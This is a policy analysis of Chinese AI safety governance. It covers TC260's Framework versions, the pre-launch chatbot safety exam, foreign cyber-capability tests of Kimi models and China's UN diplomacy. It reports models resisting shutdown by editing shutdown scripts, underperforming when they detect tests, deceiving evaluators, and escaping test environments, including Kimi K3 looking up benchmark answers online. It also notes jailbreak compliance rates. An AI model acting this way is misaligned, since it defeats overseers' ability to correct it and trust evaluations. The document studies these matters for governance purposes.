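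The same caution applies to Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks". The phrase leaves out application risks, but Xi covered them in the next sentence, where he called for preventing abuse and malicious use.

### Loss of control in the three versions

In 2024 TC260 treated loss of control mainly as a distant possibility. The last ethical risk it listed was that AI might become uncontrollable "in the future", with systems acquiring resources, copying themselves, becoming self-aware, seeking power and trying to seize control from humans.

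It also used "loss of control" in a more ordinary sense, for traffic or medical systems that fail because of improper use or an outside attack. In this sense, a system can be out of control without pursuing any goal of its own, as when a self-driving car goes off the road after a hacker interferes with it.

China Daily reported that in 2025 TC260 added a guiding principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control to version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Carnegie Endowment researchers Sheehan and Singer saw growing concern in that version about loss of control and people abusing open-source models.

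*AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes a report by a major Chinese think tank with ties to the state. The think tank acknowledged that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) might escape control, but gave this risk a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Ranking risks by their near-term likelihood is a sensible way to assign inspectors for the coming year, but a worse way to plan for a danger that could take many years of research to prevent.

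By September 2026 TC260 was writing about loss of control largely in the present tense. Version 3.0 lists unexpected model behaviour under inherent risks. It says that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around security measures. The model may even deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

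A box beside this entry gives examples from industry reports. Some models kept running after a user ordered them to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script. Some detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a better assessment. Others broke out of their isolated test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

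In TC260's account, the model behaves this way because the rules or the stop button would keep it from finishing its task. It doesn't have to be self-aware or seek power. That makes the danger more plausible and easier to study than the one TC260 described in 2024. But the box doesn't name the models or their makers, so readers can't tell whether any were Chinese. TC260 also relies there on other people's reports and gives no test results of its own.

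TC260 raises a similar concern under application risks, warning that an agent with a legitimate task might decide by itself to attack a computer system and then do so. In serious cases, it says, this could cause large-scale incidents without warning.

In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of "recursive self-improvement", in which better AI helps to make still better AI. It says that whether this will outpace people's ability to predict and control it "demands attention and vigilance", in the English wording that MIRI quotes.

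China's AI regulator also flagged loss-of-control risks, according to a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* published four days before TC260 released version 3.0.

### What TC260 recommends

The 2024 measures didn't match the danger TC260 had described. To address ethical risks, version 1.0 recommended filtering training data and checking outputs to prevent discrimination, and setting up emergency controls for AI in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors. Emergency controls could stop a faulty system but would be much less useful against one that was trying to avoid shutdown.

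In more relevant parts of version 1.0, TC260 wanted the authorities to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning abilities passed an unspecified threshold. It told developers to produce reliable alignment methods. It also asked users in key sectors to make sure that AI operated under human authorisation and that they could switch quickly to human-based methods after an accident. A hospital with such a fallback would have less reason to hesitate before turning off its AI.

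In version 3.0, TC260 ties its measures more closely to the level of risk. It grades a system by how intelligent it is and by where and how widely people use it, and matches the safeguards to the grade, so a weak chatbot with a hundred users needs less supervision than a capable agent in a power station. TC260 also recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new systems under supervision with some room for mistakes. To address loss of control, it calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The longest of the document's three appendices covers managing the risks of agents.

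Li Yangchun, whose institute helped write version 3.0, told the state broadcaster CCTV that the assessment system combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Testers are also supposed to keep changing the content, scope and scenarios of their tests as the technology develops.

Much therefore depends on how good the tests are, and TC260's own examples give reason to worry. If a model can recognise a test and behave differently during it, a company, a third party and a regulator could all test the model and reach the same wrong conclusion. Changing the tests often should help, since an unfamiliar test is probably harder to recognise, but not against a model that is careful in every situation that might be a test.

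Wang Zhiwei, who works at the CAC's data and technology centre, told CCTV that China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails.

Version 3.0 isn't binding, but Wen told CCTV, in the interview that China Daily excerpted, that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. A company that ignores it might therefore have problems when regulators check its products.

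### Xi's warning and how specialists read it

In the second of the four points in the Shanghai speech of 17 July 2026, Xi called for strengthening risk awareness and keeping AI "secure and controllable". He asked countries to take inherent and secondary risks seriously and to set up laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Near the end of the speech, he said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

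Xi didn't say who might lose control, or of what. The phrase could refer to a single AI system that doesn't follow its operator's instructions, or to a technology that develops faster than governments can regulate it. The surrounding sentence is about oversight and governance, which slightly favours the broader meaning. Elsewhere in the speech, Xi compared AI to a fine steed that should gallop "with both speed and stability". Zhang had also used a horse metaphor in 2023, a "runaway wild horse", but neither official suggested stopping AI development.

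Arcesati writes in DigiChina's collection that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control in relation to AI specifically. Xi had raised it at a Politburo study session in January 2026, but in relation to future technologies in general. Arcesati thinks the phrase probably refers to AI systems that go wrong.

Still, Arcesati doubts that China's leaders are worried about alignment risk as safety researchers understand it, which is the risk that a capable system will pursue goals its makers didn't intend and resist correction. Arcesati points to an essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech. Taken at face value, the essay suggests that the Party is moving towards a wider idea of human control, in which people keep their judgement and their power in a world full of AI. Someone who let a perfectly obedient AI system make all their decisions would have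 lost control in this sense. Arcesati sees one hint to the contrary in the word "inherent", which might show concern about flaws in the design of models.

Version 3.0 came out two months after Arcesati wrote this, and it makes the doubt harder to sustain about the officials and experts below Xi. In it, TC260 turns Xi's words into technical guidance and includes alignment risk, saying that poor alignment during training can leave a model without properly internalised safety rules. Its examples include deceiving evaluators and resisting shutdown, which are among the behaviours that alignment researchers worry about most. The text also follows Xi closely. The guiding principles that Xinhua reported at its release are nearly identical to the heading of Xi's second point, and the principle on loss of control repeats his list of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response.

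This doesn't prove that Xi meant the same thing. Experts can read their own concerns into a leader's speech, and this concern may have come from the experts, since TC260 had a principle on preventing loss of control ten months before Xi used the phrase in Shanghai. TC260's use of two terms further supports Arcesati's caution. It also uses "alignment" for a model's values, and writes that false or biased training data can disturb these and lead to illegal output, so a model that deceives its testers and a model that says forbidden things might both count as badly aligned. The word "inherent" is weaker evidence than Arcesati suggests, because TC260 lists a shortage of foreign chips as an inherent risk.

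Xiaomeng Lu, writing in the same DigiChina collection, is more confident than Arcesati that something has changed, and links the new prominence of safety to Chinese models nearing the frontier. Lu writes that when those models lagged behind, decision-makers saw the safety of foundation models (the general-purpose models on which other products depend) as a distant concern and thought regulating applications was enough. Lu now sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". Xi also gave more attention to AI safety at a national science and technology conference a few days before the Shanghai speech.

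The three versions of the Framework support Lu's description of the change. The 2024 version lists loss of control last, as a future possibility, and the 2026 version describes it partly in terms of how models already behave. The reason for the change is less certain. TC260's preface to version 3.0 attributes the new edition to what AI in general can now do, and doesn't mention China's position in the race. A specialist in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* likewise attributes most of the change to the development of the technology, and some of it to Chinese groups that promoted the issue until leaders took notice. TC260 might have written much of the same text even if Chinese models had stayed well behind American ones, because the incidents in its box would still have happened.

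Lu also suggests that China's leaders want to show foreign audiences that they have the same concerns. The Framework only partly supports this. TC260 publishes a full English version, but much of the text is practical advice to developers and users, which would be an indirect way to send foreign audiences that message.

The ChinaTalk specialist thought that Chinese leaders were considering AI safety but "haven't made up their mind" about it. Version 3.0 fits this view. Promoting innovation is still the "first priority" in its opening principles, as it was in substance in 2024. TC260 promises to study common rules on catastrophic risks and asks for vigilance on self-improving AI, but neither passage specifies when a developer should stop training a dangerous model.

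## Whether safety comes first in Chinese practice

The AI Safety Governance Framework shows what Chinese experts worry about, but it is not binding, so Chinese companies don't have to follow it. A reader can judge whether safety comes first in practice by asking whether any rule bars a company from training or releasing a model until it has been shown to be safe, who does the checking, and whether the authorities have ever stopped a model's training or release.

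China requires companies to pass a safety test before they offer a chatbot to the public, but the test mostly covers what the chatbot says. No rule in force appears to require evidence that a model can't help someone attack a power grid, or that its makers can keep control of it.

### What a company must do before a public launch

The duty comes from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. The details of the test are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025 that took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but it is meant to support filing, testing and evaluation, so a company that ignores it takes a risk. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax,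 which are among China's main AI developers, helped draft this standard for testing services like their own.

A company that wants to launch a chatbot goes through roughly these steps:

1. It works out whether the rules apply. Article 2 of the Interim Measures covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The duty to file falls on services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).
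2. It cleans the training data. The company samples each source before and after collecting from it, and drops any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Then it filters the rest.
3. It prepares the test. This takes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, at least 2,000 questions to see what the model generates, at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The company updates the keywords every week and the questions every month.
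4. It assesses the data and the model against the pass marks in the table below.
5. It files with the local office of the internet regulator, the CAC, and the service then goes through national filing. A company that only builds an app on somebody else's filed model registers the app locally.
6. It keeps watch after the launch. Staff monitor the service, the company suspends users who keep entering illegal content, and it repeats the safety assessment after every important update.

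| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers to the test questions | 1,000 questions checked by people, 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

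A company must pass this exam before release, and it can't make up for failing by arguing that its product is useful. China therefore does have a version of the safety premise for services offered to the public, but what it requires depends on what the exam counts as "safe".

### What the exam covers

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups and sets a minimum number of questions for each type.

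| Group of risks | Types | Questions per type | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copying | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Errors in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| All | 31 | | 1,130 |

Since the bank needs at least 2,000 questions, the company decides what to do with the other 870.

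Three of the 31 types are plainly about protecting the state: inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, endangering national security or the country's image, and promoting separatism or instability. The exam must include at least 150 questions on these three, or 13% of the required minimum. The whole "socialist core values" group makes up 35%, but it also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which many governments would want to keep out of a chatbot's answers. The exam requires more questions on discrimination than on that entire group, so it is not mostly political.

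The standard's list of risks doesn't explicitly include biological or chemical weapons, hacking, or a model that resists its operators. A question about making a poison could count under terrorism or harm to another person's health, and a careful company could use some of its 870 spare questions to test for such dangers, but the standard doesn't require it. The standard also tests a model mainly by asking it questions, which isn't a good way to find out what an agent would do with access to a computer network. Companies do have to inspect their models for backdoors and watch for attempts to manipulate them, but those measures protect the models from attackers and don't address harm the models could do to other people.

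Another problem with the pass marks is that every failure counts the same, however serious it is. Suppose 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 were about promoting terrorism. A model that answered all 50 unacceptably and the rest acceptably would score 97.5%, above the 90% it needs. The separate refusal test might not catch the problem either. If 20 of the 500 questions the model should refuse were about terrorism and it answered only those 20, it would still have refused 96%. A percentage is a sensible measure for insults, which each do limited harm, but a poor one for instructions on making a nerve agent, because a single accurate answer could be enough.

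The list of risks has also changed less than the official guidance. An earlier version of the exam, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, dates from February 2024 and also listed 31 risks. Loss of control appeared in TC260's Framework seven months later and has become more prominent in each version. TC260 is responsible for both documents, so the gap between them is probably not due to ignorance.

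The drafters tried to stop companies from passing by making their models refuse everything. A model may refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer, and these must cover China's political system, beliefs, image and history, among other subjects. Some Chinese models nevertheless avoid these subjects. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which measures whether models will help with propaganda, includes a test with 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, for example about Tiananmen Square in 1989. Chinese models had complied with fewer requests than most Western ones, and the test showed that part of the difference at two Chinese companies came from political censorship. By comparison, Claude Opus 5, an American model, complied with 83% of requests involving the claims critical of China and 70% of those involving harmless claims. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a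 Chinese model is safe, unless the tester also checks what it refuses.

### Who checks, and what they have stopped

The company does most of the checking itself. It builds the question banks, runs the tests and keeps the records, although regulators and outside testing institutions can use the same standard to check its work. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

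The procedure hasn't prevented a large number of launches. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services completed national filing between April 2024 and the end of 2025, 446 of them in 2025. Digital Policy Alert reports another 48 for January and February 2026 and 72 for March and April, for a total of 868.

These figures count only the services that passed, not the companies that failed, waited or gave up, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. The CAC does act against products that are already available. In June 2025 it reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including services that had not filed, in a campaign against misuse of the technology. This is evidence that the authorities enforce rules on content and registration, but it is little guide to whether they would hold back a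 model because of its capabilities.

### What binds the developers of the most capable models

China still has no general AI law, and recent plans to speed up work on one haven't changed what companies must do. Instead, agencies have regulated AI one use at a time. The law firm Han Kun (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, traces this approach from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms to the 2026 measures on human-like chatbots, on top of general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The firm considers the system basically complete.

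The Interim Measures regulate services offered to the public, so they don't cover what a company does before it offers one. Suppose a company trains a model that can design dangerous viruses and lets only its own researchers use it. Article 2 exempts the company because it offers nothing to the public. Other laws would punish it if somebody made a virus, but no regulator would have had to approve the training. A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download isn't obviously providing a service to the Chinese public either, though it probably is when it runs the same model in a chatbot.

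The history of the Interim Measures also suggests how regulators choose when safety and development conflict. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) notes that the final text was less restrictive than the draft and called for equal emphasis on development and safety. It links the change to the Party's wish for economic growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns.

In October 2026 China published draft export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. The draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure and core government systems. These rules would be much firmer than anything in the chatbot exam, but they would not limit what companies may build or use inside China, and they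 were still open for public comment on 24 October.

Some Chinese companies have promised more than the rules require. In May 2024 Zhipu AI, a Beijing company, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, together with fifteen companies from other countries. The signatories agreed to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those levels, which makes safety a strict condition of development. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments that include red-teaming (attacking their own models to find weaknesses). Both sets of commitments are voluntary, and the companies themselves decide whether they have kept them.

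The Fudan University scholar Yao (姚) defends the approach as a whole. Yao considers China unusual in developing rules and innovation in parallel, and thinks it should move towards a "full-cycle" model that builds in security from the earliest research. This is a reasonable policy, and the exam shows that part of it exists. But rules developed alongside innovation don't come before it, and Yao writes that the full-cycle model would still need new legal and technical tools.

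### The association that represents China on AI safety

Britain and the United States have government institutes that test advanced models. China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began its public work at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people about it, found that it represented China abroad but showed few signs of taking on domestic work such as testing models. It imposed no requirements on Chinese developers.

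Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) presents the case for this structure. Fu, the former vice foreign minister, said at the Paris summit that the association had government support and was equivalent to other countries' institutes. She argued that because many Chinese ministries, institutes and companies already worked on AI safety, a network let them all take part and share knowledge.

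According to Singer and colleagues, some members do test models, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their tests range from whether a model harms China's national image to whether it could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. China therefore has people who know how to run the tests missing from the launch exam. However, the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear, and a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability has no evident power to delay the model's release.

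The association's membership may also reflect the wish to balance development and safety. One surprising member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is an industrial body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent development interests.

### What foreign evaluators found

Foreign governments have published some of the most detailed tests of dangerous capabilities in Chinese models. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards). The American models tested complied with 8%.

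In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In the first, the model had to turn 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model until then. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running any code the attacker chooses on the target machine. The strongest models did so for about 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

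The second test used a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. Real networks would often be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in.

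Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, which is more worrying for the safety premise because it means Moonshot had a capable model that would help with an attack when asked. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results don't show whether those models would have refused. The evaluators published their findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, as TechInformed reports in *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Nothing in the Interim Measures required anyone in China to consider whether to allow the release, though a cautious regulator might still have allowed it because stronger models were already available.

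### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training, mainly by reinforcement learning (practice on tasks that reward success).

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot found that the model became steadily better at identifying and exploiting vulnerabilities as further training increased. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

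To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to run code of its own choice on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

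| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The size of this sacrifice depends on the comparison. The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model could not solve, from 9.5% to 19%. But further training had raised the score by 57.2 points, and the cuts lowered it by only 9.5, about a sixth of that gain. The model Moonshot released was still far better at hacking than the one the British and American testers had examined three months earlier.

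Moonshot's stated aim was to keep its open weights from pushing forward what it called "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", AsiaOne reports, which is a narrower aim than making the model harmless. The company said that the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The scores fit this aim, since Kimi K3.1 Pro would have overtaken DeepSeek's open model without the cuts. Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, such as organisations with old software that nobody has checked for years. Fu had similarly argued in Paris that open source, despite its risks, helps people find and fix safety problems.

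The weakness of a relative limit is that it never requires Moonshot to stop at a fixed level. If closed models improve every few months, the hacking ability that Moonshot may release under its own principle rises with them. The limit also depends on other companies' decisions. If an American company releases a more dangerous closed model, Moonshot can release a more dangerous open one, even though only the closed model can be withdrawn later.

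The case shows that a Chinese company will give up some capability for safety and publish how much it lost, which is more than most developers have done, but it isn't good evidence that the Chinese state puts safety first. The accounts of the release mention no official order to make the cuts. Moonshot may have been responding to the draft export controls, which came out the week before, or to foreign pressure or its own engineers. The White House had accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

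### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

The spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to American calls for a slowdown by rejecting "fear-mongering" on 14 September, then gave a milder answer the next day. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a slowdown while also arguing that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American national security. To Beijing, that could look like a plan to slow the race while making sure that China didn't win it. Guo could object to such a plan without opposing slower development itself.

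On 15 September a journalist asked more broadly about the calls for a slowdown and how China assessed AI's risks. Guo replied that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. As evidence of China's efforts, Guo cited laws, policies, ethical rules and norms for using AI, and version 3.0 of the Framework. Most of these measures aim to prevent abuse and misuse. None sets a pace for development or a point at which a company has to stop.

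Guo's answers on the two days may therefore differ more because of the questions than because of any change in policy. Guo neither accepted nor refused a slowdown in either answer. The remark about single countries and enterprises does not rule out a slowdown that governments agree on, but Guo proposed no terms for one.

### Sincere concern or strategy

People who think China's safety talk is sincere can point to how long it has lasted and how many people have joined in. MIRI's memo presents China as consistently willing to engage on AI governance since at least 2017, and quotes the president, the premier, a vice-premier, diplomats and leading scientists. The scientists are the most emphatic. Andrew Yao, who helps lead the association, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Zeng Yi, another of its leaders, signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant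 AI experiments.

The memo is weaker evidence of the state's position than its length suggests, because the scientists give their own views and most of the official statements are calls for international cooperation rather than promises to restrain Chinese companies. The memo also dates the association to June 2025, but it launched in Paris four months earlier.

Statements addressed to Chinese readers are harder to dismiss as diplomacy. Singer and colleagues mention two. In 2021 the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that called for AI to remain always under human control, five years before Xi used the phrase in Shanghai. In July 2024 a meeting of the Party's leadership adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" and listed it alongside major public safety issues such as pandemics. The decision didn't specify which AI risks the system should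 address, and the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations.

Singer and colleagues think that the association's experts are genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government probably backs the association mainly because it wants a role in global discussions. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence up to 2025. A government can want influence abroad and also fear losing control of AI, and the officials who write the guidance may be more worried than the leaders who approve it.

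The strategic view fits the events of September better if Chinese officials talk about safety to gain a say in writing the rules than if they do so mainly to slow down their American rivals. When the heads of three American AI companies offered to slow down, Guo moved straight from their proposal to the role of the UN. If the main aim were to slow down the Americans, Chinese officials should have welcomed the offer, but Guo did not praise it, even though doing so would have required nothing of China.

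More speeches won't settle whether China puts safety first. To use invented figures, if a sincere government would give a speech like Xi's nine times in ten and a purely strategic government eight times in ten, hearing the speech multiplies the odds of sincerity by only about 1.1. If a sincere government would hold back a leading Chinese model on safety grounds three times in ten and a strategic government once in thirty, a single case would multiply the odds by nine. The multipliers differ because a government gives up more by holding back a model than by making a speech.

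Several things that China could do would be costly enough to count:

- add weapons, hacking and loss of control to the launch exam, with a pass mark that allows no serious failures
- extend the exam to open weights and to powerful models that companies use only internally
- give a testing body access to models before release and the power to delay them
- publish test results that embarrass a Chinese company
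- keep the same rules if Chinese models take the lead

The export controls, if they take effect, would be partial evidence that China puts safety first. Chinese companies would lose some business abroad, but a government that only wanted to keep the best hacking tools for itself would adopt them too. A rule that also limited hacking tools inside China would be much harder to explain by that motive.

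## The United Nations as the main channel for AI governance

Chinese officials have called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI since at least 2024 without explaining exactly what they mean. Jiang and Jiang (2026), two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, give the clearest definition in *The United Nations as the “Main Channel” for Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*. They base it on diplomatic statements and on what UN bodies do about AI.

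### What a main channel is

Jiang and Jiang write that the UN, as a main channel, would connect the many organisations that already make rules for AI, align their norms and protect the public interest. It would not have exclusive authority, and could do this job only if the other organisations cooperated. The scholars contrast a main channel with a "dominant" actor, which has strong regulatory powers, and with a "coordinator", whose work is more technical.

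Suppose that governments want a rule on reporting serious AI accidents. The UN could play at least four different roles:

| The UN's role | What happens at the UN | What others may do |
|---|---|---|
| Forum for talk | Governments compare how they handle accidents | Whatever they like |
| Main channel | Governments agree on what counts as a serious accident and what a report should contain | Regional groups and standards bodies add detail, and national regulators enforce the rule |
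| Sole channel | Governments reach the same agreement | National regulators enforce it, but no other international group makes rules on the subject |
| Regulator | A UN agency demands reports from companies and punishes those that hide accidents | National regulators help the agency |

The table mixes up how much power the UN has with whether anyone else may make international rules. The UN could be the only channel and still have no way to enforce anything.

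The UN's Global Dialogue on AI is currently a forum for discussion, but Chinese officials want more. In August 2026, Sun, the Foreign Ministry's AI coordinator, called for "universally accepted international rules and coordination mechanisms". However, the main Chinese texts on AI governance contain no request for a UN agency with the power to inspect companies or punish governments.

In some statements, China comes close to calling for the UN to be the only channel for AI governance. In September 2024 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told a UN meeting that the world has "only one system and one set of rules", with the UN at its core. The translation comes from *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026), a study from the University of Łódź in Poland. The study is inconsistent about China's position. In its key findings, it describes China as treating the UN as the only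 legitimate place to make rules, but in its conclusions it calls the UN the "primary" one.

China appears to treat the UN as the primary channel for AI governance while also using others. It has signed statements on AI with the other members of BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which both have limited membership. Its 2025 Action Plan relies partly on the International Organization for Standardization, which isn't a UN body, for technical standards. Global Times reported that the spokesperson Guo Jiakun defended both talks with Washington and the UN's role in the same answer.

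Chinese officials often mention the UN's role as the main channel together with "true multilateralism", which means rule-making open to all states as equals. Ten governments that sign a declaration together are acting multilaterally in the ordinary sense, but Chinese officials would call them a "small circle" if they excluded other states. BRICS would also be a small circle by that standard, although its leaders said in July 2025 that AI governance should rest on the UN system.

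### How the wording changed

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs made eleven suggestions in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Five are mainly about managing AI well: testing it according to risk, protecting privacy, avoiding discrimination, putting ethics first and using AI itself to prevent AI risks. Most of the others concern how states should treat each other, with respect for sovereignty, equal rights to AI, decisions by consensus and a larger voice for developing countries.

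The UN appears only in the Initiative's final sentence, where the ministry supports discussions within the UN framework about establishing "an international institution to govern AI". The ministry didn't describe the institution's powers. It also didn't use the phrase "main channel", although Jiang and Jiang list the Initiative among the documents that emphasise it.

The wording then developed as follows:

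- **July 2024.** The drafters of the Shanghai Declaration, published in English as the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), called for a governance mechanism "of a global scope" and supported the UN as the main channel.
- **September 2024.** Wang Yi wanted a mechanism within the UN framework that would involve all countries.
- **July 2025.** The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which appears in full in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), kept the main channel. It supported the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which the UN was about to create, and didn't mention a further institution.
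- **September 2025.** The deputy foreign minister spoke of "gradually building" a global framework with the UN as the main channel, according to Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*.
- **July 2026.** Xi wanted such a framework "at an early date" and asked countries to "recognize the important role of the United Nations".

Xi's phrase sounds like a retreat mostly in the English version. The Chinese in the bilingual text, 切实发挥联合国的重要作用, means roughly "bring the UN's important role into real effect". With this wording Xi asks governments to act, whereas in the English he asks only for acknowledgement.

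The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), from the same Shanghai conference, uses a third wording, the "central role" of the UN. Sun went back to "main channel" in August, and so did Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, in September. The move from "main" to "important" and back doesn't matter much, because if Xi had meant to downgrade the UN, his diplomats would probably have stopped using the stronger phrase.

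The disappearance of the new institution matters more. The UN may have partly met the demand by creating the Panel and the Dialogue, or China may have decided to pursue the idea through WAICO, the Shanghai organisation it proposed in the same month as the Action Plan. In either case, China went from supporting talks about an institution that might have had real powers to supporting two UN bodies that have none. The change is smaller than it looks, because supporting talks didn't commit China to accepting their result.

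### What Chinese officials emphasise

The Action Plan is mainly a programme for spreading AI. Most of its thirteen points are about building computing infrastructure, sharing data, supporting open-source software, saving energy and using AI in industry and public services. Point 10 covers safety, and point 11 covers both the UN's role as main channel and the aim of helping developing countries catch up.

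Chinese diplomats at the UN have the same priorities. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło collected 794 documents from the website of China's UN mission, all in Chinese and from 2024 and 2025. They marked passages by theme and counted how often passages about AI also covered another theme.

| Theme combined with AI | Share (rounded) | Number of passages |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 40% | 165 |
| Governance | 29% | 121 |
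| Security | 13% | 54 |
| Society | 9% | 36 |
| Economy | 7% | 29 |
| Hegemony and the West | 2% | 7 |

The diplomats linked AI to development three times as often as to security. This is further evidence against the strict reading of the safety premise, but it isn't strong, because a diplomat can mention a condition once and mean it, and most UN members want to hear about development.

The last row is surprising because Chinese officials often complain about small circles. The researchers found only one more such passage when they also counted mentions of the United States. Chinese diplomats may save their criticism of Washington for other subjects, or they may criticise it without naming it, and a coder could easily classify such criticism as "governance".

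Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło also say the diplomats leave out several subjects, including surveillance, data governance, data flows between countries, enforcement and the power of private companies. This finding is less solid than the table, because none of these subjects was among the themes they coded. It also applies only to the speeches. The Shanghai Declaration covers data protection and the free flow of data, and one point of the Action Plan is about data. Surveillance by governments and the enforcement of international rules are much harder to find in either document.

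### The argument for making rules at the UN

Chinese officials don't present their case as a formal argument. Ma came closest in September 2025, with five principles that begin with sovereign equality and reach the UN's role at the third. Put together with other official texts, the reasoning goes like this:

1. AI's effects cross borders, so no country can deal with them alone.
2. Those affected should have a say in the rules.
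3. Only the UN includes every state.
4. States are equals, whatever their size, strength or political system.
5. So governments should make the rules at the UN.

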